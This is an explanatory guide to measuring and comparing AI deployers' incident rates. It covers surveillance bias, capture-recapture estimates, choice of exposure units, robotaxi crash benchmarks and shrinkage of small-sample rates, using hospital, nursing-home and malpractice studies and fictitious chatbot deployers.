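Surveillance bias arises when one organisation looks harder for a problem than another and so appears to have more of it. Blood clots after surgery can be hard to detect without a scan, and some hospitals scan far more patients than others. US authorities published each hospital's clot rate as a measure of quality. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) studied this bias in 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 US hospitals.

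After adjustment for patients' risk, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least (32 scans per 1,000 patients) found 5.0 clots per 1,000, while the quarter that scanned most (167 scans per 1,000) found 13.5. Hospitals that scored best on size, accreditations and quality programmes gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those that scored worst (95.5% against 93.3%), but had higher clot rates (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000).

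Hospitals with more clots have more reason to scan, which may explain part of the pattern, but the number of clots per scan suggests it isn't the main explanation. Hospitals that scanned least found about one clot for every 6 scans, and those that scanned most found one for every 12. If sicker patients were the only reason for the extra scans, those scans should have found clots about as often as the others. The lower yield would be expected if the hospitals that scanned most also scanned patients with milder symptoms or none.

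An AI deployer that pays people to read its chatbot's conversations will find failures that a less careful rival never learns about, just as a hospital that scans every patient will find illnesses that other hospitals miss.

### Nursing homes with the lowest fall rates

Self-reported data can make the least reliable reporters look the safest. US nursing homes must report residents' serious falls, and a government website publishes each home's fall rate. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used hospitals' Medicare claims to find residents hospitalized for falls, then checked whether their nursing homes had reported those falls. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported them.

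Homes with published rates of 2% or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of these falls, while those with rates of 5% or more had failed to report about one-third. If the same shares applied to all serious falls, a home with a published rate of 2% would have a true rate of about 6%, and a home with a published rate of 5% would have a true rate of about 7.5%. The published rates would make the second home look 2.5 times as dangerous as the first, although its true rate would be only 1.25 times as high.

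HHS OIG couldn't calculate the true rates, because the published figures include falls that its study didn't cover. But it describes one home in New York that had 13 falls of the kind the study covered and reported 3 of them. The home's published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top rating, five stars.

### The reversal threshold

A rater who doesn't know the recording probabilities can still work out how unequal they would have to be to change a ranking. For B and A, the formula is:

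**true rate ratio = recorded rate ratio ÷ recording ratio**

The recording ratio is the probability that one of B's incidents reaches the database divided by the same probability for A. B's recorded rate is 1.67 times A's, so the two are equally safe if the recording ratio is also 1.67, and A is less safe if the ratio is higher. This reversal threshold is the higher recorded rate divided by the lower one. It is 2.0 for C and B, and 3.3 for C and A.

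The threshold becomes useful when the rater compares it with differences in reporting that someone has measured. The nursing-home study provides several:

| Nursing homes compared | Share of serious falls reported | Ratio | Enough to reverse B and A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned and for-profit | 67% and 55% | 1.2 | No |
| Rural and other | 69% and 52% | 1.3 | No |
| South Dakota and Washington, DC | 79% and 36% | 2.2 | Yes |
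| Highest and lowest published fall rates | About two-thirds and one-third | About 2 | Yes |

The law required all these homes to report the same kind of event on the same form. AI incidents mostly reach databases through journalists and lawyers, so AI deployers probably differ more than nursing homes do. A threshold of 1.67 is too low to support a claim that B is worse than A. The threshold for C and A is higher than any ratio in the table, but C has only one record, so chance could easily explain the gap.

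A rater can also turn doubt about the recording ratio into a probability. Mengesha and colleagues attach an "uncertainty factor" to estimates of harm and exposure, and a rater can attach one to the recording ratio too. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate, assuming its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the rater's best guess is that A's and B's incidents are equally likely to surface, with a factor of 2, there is about a 7% chance that the ratio exceeds 1.67 and the ranking is wrong. With a factor of 3, the chance is 18%. If the best guess is instead that B's incidents are 1.5 times as likely to surface, with a factor of 2, the chance is 38%.

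These percentages are only as good as the factor, and Mengesha and colleagues offer no formal method for estimating it. They also leave out chance variation in the counts. Their advantage is that the rater has to state an assumption that others can dispute. A rater who ranks companies by unadjusted recorded rates implicitly assumes that the ratio is exactly 1.

### Capture-recapture

When two sources cover the same incidents, researchers can use the overlap to estimate how many both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

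Suppose news reports contain 60 of a deployer's incidents and court filings contain 40, with 20 in both. The news therefore covered half of the incidents that reached the courts (20 of 40). If it also covered half of all incidents, its 60 are half of the total:

**estimated total = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120**

The two sources together contain 80 different incidents (60 + 40 − 20), so an estimated 40 more went unrecorded and the recording probability is about 67%. Even if the method's assumptions hold, these estimates are rough because the overlap is only 20 incidents. By a common approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the total is about 90 to 146.

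The main assumption is that the sources are independent, so that an incident's presence in one doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. Sources that copy the same news break this assumption. Suppose 10 of the 20 shared incidents reached the second source only because its editors had read the first. Without copying, the second source would have found 30 incidents, 10 of them in common, and the estimate would have been 60 × 30 / 10 = 180. Copying makes the first source look more complete than it is, which lowers the estimate by 60 incidents.

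Some incidents are also easier for everyone to find, which has the same effect. If each source has an 80% chance of recording each of 50 dramatic incidents and a 20% chance of recording each of 100 dull ones, each source will contain about 60 incidents (40 dramatic and 20 dull), with about 36 in common (32 dramatic and 4 dull). The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 incidents, although there were 150. Separate calculations for the dramatic and dull incidents give the right totals of 50 and 100, so a rater should split the records by severity or type of harm where each group has enough records.

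Other errors make the estimate too high. If coders fail to recognise 5 of the 20 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 120 to 160. Using sources that cover different countries or languages also raises the estimate, because they will have few incidents in common, however complete each one is in its own area.

Two real sources can overlap very little. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) compared five years of patients' complaints with staff's incident reports at one large London hospital organisation. Only 446 events appeared in both, in 7.6% of the 5,265 complaints and 0.6% of the 81,077 staff reports.

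Putting those totals into the formula would give a meaningless estimate of about 957,000 incidents. Many complaints concern matters such as rudeness that staff wouldn't report as safety incidents, so the two sources don't sample the same set of events. They aren't independent either, because patients' concerns had prompted 123 of the 446 matching staff reports (27.6%). Leaving out those 123 would raise any estimate by about 38%.

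Staff reports that matched a complaint were also 5.8 times as likely as others to be classed as serious incidents. But of the 78 matched events that patients described as causing major harm or death, staff had recorded 69% as near misses or as causing little or no harm. A rater who counts only severe incidents could therefore get a different overlap depending on whether the coder follows the patient's account or the staff's.

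### Overlap between the AI incident databases

Researchers have already done much of the work of matching AI incidents across databases. Allmendinger and colleagues' merged corpus has 2,872 incidents from the AIID and the AIAAIC repository and another 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. A rater could use matches of this kind to calculate a capture-recapture estimate.

That estimate would probably be too low, because all three databases depend heavily on the news. An incident that no newspaper covered is likely to be missing from all of them, and their overlap can't show how many such incidents there are. Allmendinger and colleagues' rule of keeping doubtful matches separate would raise the estimate by reducing the overlap. Since nobody knows which error is larger, the result couldn't safely be treated as a minimum.

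It would be better to pair sources that work differently, such as insurers' claims and users' complaints. Even then, the method suits whole industries better than single deployers. For example, B's 5 records might come from two sources with 3 incidents each and 1 in common, which implies a total of 9. If the sources had 4 and 3 incidents with 2 in common, the estimate would be 6. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero.

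### Searching every deployer equally

The most reliable remedy is for the rater to look for unreported incidents, using the same method and effort at every deployer it rates. Searching at only one company would create the surveillance bias that made careful hospitals look dangerous.

For example, Allmendinger and colleagues mention an audit in which outsiders measured the errors of several providers' AI systems and published the results. The providers later narrowed the gaps in their systems' accuracy. But such an audit measures how often a system fails a test, not how often it harms someone.

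A rater has three main ways to search:

- **Audits.** Testers put the same few hundred scripted requests to each chatbot. This needs little cooperation from the deployer, but it has no real victims and covers only the failures that the testers thought of.
- **User surveys.** The rater asks a random sample of each deployer's users whether the system has harmed them. With 2,000 users per deployer, a survey could just about distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 3%. It misses people who never realised that the chatbot was wrong.
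- **Log samples.** Reviewers read a random sample of real conversations. This finds harm that users didn't notice, but the deployer has to open its logs and protect its users' privacy.

Random log samples work badly for rare harms. If a chatbot causes 3 incidents per million conversations, a sample of 20,000 has a 94% chance of containing none. A language model could instead screen 5 million conversations from each deployer, which should contain about 15 incidents at that rate. People would read everything the model flagged and a random sample of the rest, to estimate how many incidents it had missed at each deployer.

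A search also provides the independent second source that capture-recapture needs. Suppose the rater searches A's and B's logs equally thoroughly:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the database | 12 | 5 |
| Incidents that the search found | 40 | 8 |
| Incidents in both | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated recording probability | 10% (4 of 40) | 25% (2 of 8) |
| Estimated total | 120 | 20 |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 3.0 | 2.0 |

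B's incidents are 2.5 times as likely to reach the database, which is above the threshold of 1.67, so A now looks worse. But this result depends on very few matches. If only 1 of B's incidents had appeared in both sources, its estimated total would be 40, or 4.0 per million, and B would look worse again. The search's own counts are more stable. They give a rate of 1.0 per million for A (40 in 40 million) and 0.8 for B (8 in 10 million), which suggests that the two are about equally safe.

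Raters without access to logs can use the nursing-home method and look for evidence of the harm elsewhere. For example, a rater of AI transcription in clinics could check how often doctors later correct the notes and whether the clinics reported those errors. If one deployer refuses to allow a search, the rater shouldn't compare its raw records with what a search found at another.

### When bias cancels in a trend

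Even if incident counts can't rank deployers, they can show one deployer's trend as long as the recording probability stays the same. Otherwise, any change in it becomes part of the trend:

**recorded growth = true growth × growth in recording probability**

That condition often fails in practice. Howell and colleagues counted 66,931 reports from English acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. The annual count rose at least sixteenfold because more hospitals had joined the system and staff had become used to reporting, not because hospitals had become that much more dangerous.

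The US hospital studies allow a more direct check, because the inspector general's office measured harm independently each time. It found that the share of Medicare patients harmed changed little, from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018, while the share of harm events that hospitals captured rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%. Hospitals' own records would therefore have shown harm rising to between 2.3 and 3.4 times its earlier level. Some of that apparent rise would come from the wider range of systems in the later study, but incident databases add new sources too.

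A scandal can, within weeks, change the probability that an incident is recorded. After a widely reported death, journalists look for similar cases, lawyers advertise for clients, and users recognise what happened to them. Suppose a scandal breaks at the start of a year in which deployer A has 24 records, up from 12 the year before, with the same number of conversations. If 10 of the 24 records describe events from the first year, sorting by event date gives 22 incidents in the first year and 14 in the second, so the count falls instead of doubling. The second year's count will grow as later reports come in, so the rater should wait until incidents from both years have had equal time to surface.

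Comparing severe with mild incidents may also help. If attention is the cause, records of mild incidents should increase more, because the press would have covered most of the severe ones anyway. The rater needs to check that assumption, because hospitals in the 2025 study were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

A new reporting law is easier to adjust for because its starting date is known. The rater should mark each record that exists only because of the law and keep a second count without these records. If a deployer goes from 20 incidents to 30, but 12 of the 30 came only from mandatory reports, the figure to compare with the earlier 20 is 18. This second count can still be too low if journalists stop looking for incidents that companies now have to report.

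Gradual changes in the recording probability are harder to spot than sudden ones caused by scandals or laws. If newspapers lose interest in chatbot errors and the probability falls by 10% a year, the database will record 41% fewer incidents a year after five years, even if safety has not improved. A rater can detect this decline by repeating the same search every year or two and checking what share of the incidents it finds is already in the database.

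## Finding a measure of exposure

Even with a complete list of incidents, a ranking of deployers by incident count would mostly reflect their size, so a rater divides the count by exposure. The rater must first choose a measure of exposure, and that choice alone can reverse a ranking.

### Choosing a unit

Suppose the fictitious deployers A and B, with 12 and 5 recorded incidents, disclose three measures of use:

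| Measure | A's use | B's use | A's rate | B's rate | Looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | – | – | 12 | 5 | A |
| Conversations | 40 million | 10 million | 0.30 per million | 0.50 per million | B |
| Users | 2 million | 4 million | 6.0 per million | 1.25 per million | A |
| Revenue | $24 million | $5 million | 0.5 per $1 million | 1.0 per $1 million | B |

A's users averaged 20 conversations each over the year, compared with 2.5 for B's. A single conversation with A's chatbot is less likely to lead to a recorded incident than one with B's, but a customer's full year of conversations is more likely to. The rater therefore has to know whether the reader of the rating needs the risk per conversation or the risk per customer per year.

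Each additional unit of exposure should give the harm another chance to happen. A suitable unit is a conversation for a wrong drug dose, a decision for an unfair loan refusal, and a mile for a crash. Dependence on a companion chatbot builds up over weeks, so months of use per person would suit it better than conversations. Revenue has the advantage that accountants audit it, but it is the weakest choice for measuring safety, because if B doubled its prices and kept its customers, its incident rate would halve.

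The unit must also cover every activity that could have produced the incidents. *Beyond complication rates* (2026), a study of compensation claims over neurosurgery, had no figure for surgical activity. It notes that a count of operations wouldn't have covered all the claims, because some arose from diagnosis or follow-up. Similarly, a hospital that divides all its AI incidents by the number of scans its AI system read will overstate the rate if some incidents came from an appointments chatbot.

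Even within one company, published figures can differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. But suicidal signs appear in 0.05% of messages, compared with 0.03% for signs of attachment. Part of that gap may come from the definitions, since the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and the user figure only explicit ones.

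### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues require the analyst to choose the unit of measurement before looking at any data. Their "monitoring question" has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For a clinic's chatbot, it might be "Among conversations with patients (subject) about a medicine (opportunity), in how many does the chatbot give a dangerous dose (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe)?" The first two parts define exposure, and the third defines harm.

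The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | Crash reports filed with a regulator |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | Census figures multiplied by a survey of how many people met a scam |
| 3 | Asking experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
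| 4 | Abstaining | The experts can't agree, or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude |

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The trend is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls. It is "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per use rises, and "receding" if both fall. The number of victims can still rise every year under a mitigating trend, so the label should appear with the underlying totals.

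### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked case is the question about US users, chatbots and self-harm for which the incident databases gave such unstable totals. Mengesha and colleagues found no direct measurement, so they built tier 2 estimates in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave about 34 million US chatbot users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
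2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. That makes about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied the two, which gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

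Harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. With uncertainty included, the estimated probabilities were 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

The two estimates are less separate than they are meant to be in the framework. Harm is calculated as exposure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so exposure largely cancels out when one estimate is divided by the other. The fall in harm per use therefore comes almost entirely from the third and weakest step.

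OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to make the model fail. Both the announcement and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warn that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high. The tests would not distort the trend if they exaggerated failure equally in both years, but other evidence suggests a smaller improvement. The assumed shares fall by 87%, from 60% to 8%, whereas clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired ones from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o, its predecessor until that summer.

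OpenAI also estimates that undesired responses fell by 65% in real use as it introduced its new safeguards. A cautious assumption is that the rate of these responses did not improve before October 2025 and then fell by 65%. If use grew steadily, the last three months had about 36% of that year's conversations, so the average rate for 2025 would be about 23% below 2024's (0.36 × 65%) instead of 45% below. With the same uncertainty, the classifier would then assign a probability of about 65% to "unclassifiable". Harm per use probably fell, but the evidence is weaker than the published label suggests.

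Extending one company's figures to the whole industry is unlikely to distort the estimate much. If the other chatbots had a third of the conversations and didn't improve at all, the harmful share for 2025 would be about 42%, still well below 60%. Mengesha and colleagues are more worried about character chatbots. These have fewer users but are popular with teenagers, who account for most of the widely reported deaths, so the industry average can fall while the risk to teenagers rises.

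None of this can rank deployers, because Google hadn't published the equivalent figure for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, as of May 2026, and a calculation that applies OpenAI's error rate to every company can't show which company is worse.

### Questions that ended without an answer

Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three other questions, including how many large financial companies suffer data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their best source recorded 117 breaches at large financial companies in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose by 40%. They attribute the apparent fall to noise and to changes in who contributed data, and the actual number of attacks is unknown.

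For wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, they could roughly estimate exposure from the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology, but they could not estimate harm. Documented cases number in the single digits each year, federal agencies alone had made about 60,000 searches, and nothing connects the two numbers. The dates also don't match, since the question compares 2024 with 2025 but the harm counts are for 2022 and 2024.

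Investment scams that use deepfakes had the opposite problem. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, so harm was probably rising. But there is no count of the scams people received and ignored.

Two of these three cases involve attackers, whose attempts can go undetected. A deployer can count the attacks on its chatbot that its filters detect, but dividing incidents by that count can be misleading. A company that installs a better filter will detect more attempts, so its incidents per detected attempt will fall even if just as many attacks succeed.

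### Crash reports without mileage

Automated driving in the United States is the best existing test of whether outsiders can compare AI deployers by incident rate. Since 2021, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone or sent them to hospital, set off an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or caused enough property damage. Narrower rules apply to driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver.

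The latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must now report severe crashes within five days and others monthly. Minor crashes of automated vehicles must be reported only above a threshold of property damage, and usually only one company reports each crash. A crash of a driver-assistance car is no longer reportable merely because the car needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects to. Reports could therefore drop after June 2025 even if the cars have not improved. NHTSA has since proposed to continue the data collection for three more years, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports the proposal.

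NHTSA warns against using its crash counts to compare companies. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the agency can't adjust the counts for exposure. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may also report more crashes than one that relies on owners to report them. Companies can ask to keep the software version and crash description confidential, which leaves a coder without much of the information they would need.

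Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing mileage for the whole industry. They divided 537 crashes in 2024 by about 57 million miles and 1,021 crashes in 2025 by about 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is less reliable because they scaled it up from that of Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, using the average of its share of the miles (49%) and its share of the crash reports (68%). Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often as its rivals, which is what a rater would want to find out. Using only one of the two shares would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate, but the new damage threshold applied for half of 2025 and probably accounts for some of the fall.

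### Waymo against human drivers

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, shows how much work it takes to calculate a fair crash rate. The researchers started with the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of redundant records, then dropped about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the vehicle wasn't on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736. Because human drivers rarely report scrapes to the police, the researchers kept only the 22% of those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

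Waymo vehicles had 89 of these crashes. The 64 with no human driver occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of about 1.3 per million miles, which is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 50 such crashes, and Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 10. Waymo had more than either, so it looks like the most dangerous of the three by count alone. IIHS calculated no crash rate for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo discloses its driverless miles. Cruise's rate would equal Waymo's driverless rate if its vehicles had covered about 39 million miles, and would be double Waymo's if they had covered half that distance.

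Waymo publishes a comparison of its own, which had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It gives these rates for crashes in which anyone was injured:

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
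| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police records of passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts raised it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the overall difference would be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that allowance. A company's analysis of its own safety deserves suspicion, but the IIHS researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes in the earlier data, though they too had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

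### Adjusting for the type of use

The benchmark crash rates for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco differ more than threefold, so a company's raw crash rate partly reflects where it chose to operate. A robotaxi company with 2.5 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix would have a higher rate than human drivers there, while one with 3 per million in San Francisco would have less than half the human rate.

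Chatbots need the same adjustment, because a mistake about medicines can injure someone and a mistake about shoe sizes usually can't. There is no human benchmark for most chatbots, but a rater can use the average recorded rate across other deployers for each type of use, and calculate how many incidents a deployer would have at those rates:

**expected incidents = sum over types of use of (conversations × average recorded rate)**

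Suppose the average is 0.8 recorded incidents per million conversations for medical advice and 0.1 for shopping help.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 10 million | 8 million |
| Shopping conversations | 30 million | 2 million |
| Expected incidents | 11 | 6.6 |
| Recorded incidents | 12 | 5 |
| Recorded ÷ expected | 1.09 | 0.76 |

B has the higher incident rate per conversation, but fewer incidents than an average deployer would have doing the same work. The method also removes some reporting bias. If medical incidents are twice as likely as shopping incidents to reach the news, whichever company is involved, the average rates already include that difference.

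The ratios can still mislead when deployers do very different work. Suppose A and B both had 0.4 incidents per million medical conversations and 0.2 per million shopping conversations. A would have 10 incidents against 11 expected (0.91), and B would have 3.6 against 6.6 (0.55). B would look much better only because a larger share of its conversations are of the kind in which both deployers have fewer incidents than average. Where there are enough records, the rater should compare deployers within each kind of work, such as medical advice, and leave out the combined ratio.

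A rater should adjust for the task but not for the deployer's precautions. If chatbots without human review cause more harm, treating "no human review" as a type of use would excuse the companies that skipped it. Adjusting for the task is less useful to an insurer that covers all of a deployer's chatbots, because the insurer pays for the harm that occurs, including harm that comes from taking on dangerous work.

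### What anaesthetists learned without a denominator

Some of the most useful work on closed claims was done without an exposure figure. In the early 1980s, anaesthesiologists were 3% of the doctors that US malpractice insurers covered but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patients' injuries. Their professional society began sending volunteer anaesthesiologists to insurers' offices to code closed claims on a standard form. By 2011, the project had 8,954 claims (Metzner, Posner and colleagues, *Closed claims' analysis*).

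*The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes 14 cases among the first 900 claims in which young, healthy patients suffered sudden cardiac arrest under spinal anaesthesia. Staff had handled each arrest appropriately, yet six patients died and the rest had permanent brain damage. One hospital might see such a case once in decades and put it down to bad luck. Taken together, the cases suggested a mechanism, poor blood flow to the brain during chest compression, and a remedy, giving adrenaline early. Later reports by others supported the remedy.

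The claims also showed how often patients were harmed by a lack of oxygen. The society's standards committee considered this evidence when it required monitors for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide monitor detects when a breathing tube has been placed in the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, and claims for that error had nearly disappeared by 2007.

The project couldn't establish the risk of an anaesthetic because insurers didn't know how many their doctors had given. Death and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 31% in the 1990s, but that share could have fallen without any drop in the number of severe claims. If 56 of every 100 claims were severe at first, and minor claims then rose from 44 to 125 while severe ones stayed at 56, the severe share would also be 31%. Cheney acknowledges this and relies on falling insurance premiums as a sign that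 severe injuries declined.

A separate registry of cardiac arrests in children could report a rate, 2.7 arrests per 10,000 anaesthetics, because the participating hospitals also counted the anaesthetics they gave.

AI incident records can support the same kind of learning. If several agents delete data after the same misleading error message, that points to a cause. If a deployer announces a repair and the identical failure happens again, the repair didn't fully work. Both conclusions hold without a measure of exposure, and a buyer can ask about both problems before signing a contract. But neither shows that the deployer is more dangerous than its rivals, whose failures may have had less publicity.

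### What to ask deployers to disclose

A rater who wants rates needs a few figures from each deployer, for the same period and legal entity as the incident count:

- Conversations, decisions or other units of use, by month and by product, so that the rater can match exposure to the date of each incident.
- The number of different users, since totals of conversations hide how much each person relies on the system.
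- A breakdown by type of use, by country and, where the deployer knows it, by age group.
- The share of outputs that a person checks before they take effect.
- The dates of new model versions, and of any change in how the company counts.
- Test runs with access to live systems, as a separate total.

Waymo's disclosure is a good model. The company publishes miles by city and the federal report numbers behind each of its crash rates, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

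Deployers will have a reason to inflate these numbers. If A added 10 million sessions in which a visitor opened the chat window and typed nothing, its rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 per million. A could also relabel shopping questions as medical ones to raise its expected number of incidents. The rater should define a conversation, such as at least one message from a user and one reply, and have an auditor check in a random sample of logs that conversations meet the definition and are labeled correctly.

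Some deployers will refuse to disclose their use. The rater can then try a tier 2 estimate, but must account for its uncertainty when comparing deployers. If the rater estimates from web traffic that B had between 5 and 20 million conversations, B's 5 incidents give a rate between 0.25 and 1.0 per million. A's rate of 0.30 lies inside that range, so the rater can't tell which deployer has the higher rate. The rater should then publish the count, state that the company has not disclosed its use, and give no rate, as IIHS did with Cruise and Zoox.

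## Turning coded records into a rating with its uncertainty

The three fictitious chatbot deployers have 12 recorded incidents in 40 million conversations, 5 in 10 million, and 1 in 1 million. Such small counts vary a lot by chance, so a rater needs to know how far each rate could be from the deployer's long-run rate.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. That gives these 95% intervals for each deployer's recorded rate per million conversations:

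| Deployer | Recorded rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.52 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.16 to 1.17 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

C's interval contains both A's and B's, so C could be the best or the worst of the three. A and B are also hard to tell apart. If they had the same recorded rate, B would still have at least 5 of their 17 combined records about 24% of the time.

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because AI incidents are often not independent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers, so one defective model can cause incidents at many companies. One fault can also cause several incidents at the same company. If A's 12 incidents came from four faults that caused three incidents each, A effectively has four observations, and its interval widens to between 0.08 and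 0.77.

### Pulling estimates towards the average

An insurer that must quote C a premium before more data arrive can combine C's record with what it knows about similar companies. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the group average.

The usual method for counts is the gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that deployers' underlying rates vary according to a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that never goes below zero, and that each deployer's count then varies by chance around its own rate. The gamma distribution is the prior, meaning what the rater believes about a deployer before seeing its record. It works like a stock of imaginary experience that the rater adds to everyone's data:

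**estimated rate = (recorded incidents + prior incidents) / (exposure + prior exposure)**

If the prior is equivalent to 3.5 incidents in 10 million conversations, an average of 0.35 per million, then C's estimate is (1 + 3.5) / (1 + 10), or about 0.41 incidents per million.

| Deployer | Recorded rate | Estimated rate | 95% interval | Weight on own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.48 | 0.80 |
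| B | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.19 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.12 to 0.86 | 0.09 |

B has replaced C as the worst, but only by a tiny margin. Under the model, there is a 55% chance that B's rate is higher than C's and a 75% chance that it is higher than A's. Neither probability is high enough to support a public ranking.

Insurers use the same calculation under the name of credibility. Finger, in *Merit Rating for Doctor Professional Liability Insurance*, applies it to malpractice premiums. The estimate is a weighted average of the policyholder's own rate and the group's:

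**estimated rate = weight × own rate + (1 − weight) × group average**

**weight = exposure / (exposure + prior exposure)**

For C, the weight is 1/11, or 0.09, and the estimate is again 0.41 (0.09 × 1.0 + 0.91 × 0.35). C's own record therefore gets only 9% of the weight, and the remaining 91% comes from other companies.

### Where the prior comes from

The rater estimates the prior from the spread of counts in a larger group of deployers. Suppose 60 similar companies each had 10 million conversations and an average of 3.5 recorded incidents. If they all had the same underlying rate, chance alone would give their counts a variance of about 3.5. If the variance is actually 7, the other half must come from differences between the companies. The ratio of variance to mean gives the size of the prior:

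**variance / mean = 1 + exposure / prior exposure**

Here the ratio is 2, so the prior has the same weight as 10 million conversations, the amount used above. If the companies differed more, the ratio would be higher and the prior would have less weight.

Three deployers are far too few for this calculation, and its result can change which deployer ranks last. If the prior had the weight of only 1 million conversations, C's estimate would be 0.68, still the worst of the three. B ranks last only if the prior has the weight of more than about 5.9 million. A rater should therefore publish the prior and check whether reasonable alternatives change any deployer's grade.

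It is better to group deployers by what their systems do than by which model they use. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. After the earlier adjustment for medical and shopping conversations, A had 12 incidents against 11 expected, and B had 5 against 6.6. Adding 3.5 to both numbers for each company gives ratios of 1.07 for A and 0.84 for B. A now looks slightly worse than B, which is another reason not to rank them.

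### What shrinkage hides about small deployers

Shrinkage keeps a small deployer from getting a bad rating because of a few chance incidents, but it also makes a dangerous small deployer look ordinary. C handles a million conversations a year. If its true recorded rate were 2.0 per million, almost six times the average, it would have about two incidents a year, but its estimate after one year would be 0.50, only 1.4 times the average. C's own record would take ten years to count as much as the prior.

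The method also assumes that small deployers resemble the rest of the group, which may be wrong, since a small company may have nobody whose job is to check the chatbot. Evidence from American doctors gives some reason for concern. Studdert and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims*, followed 480,894 doctors and found that those with five or more paid claims had more than twice the odds of moving into solo practice as doctors with none. Rating all solo practices as average would therefore have been too generous to some of them.

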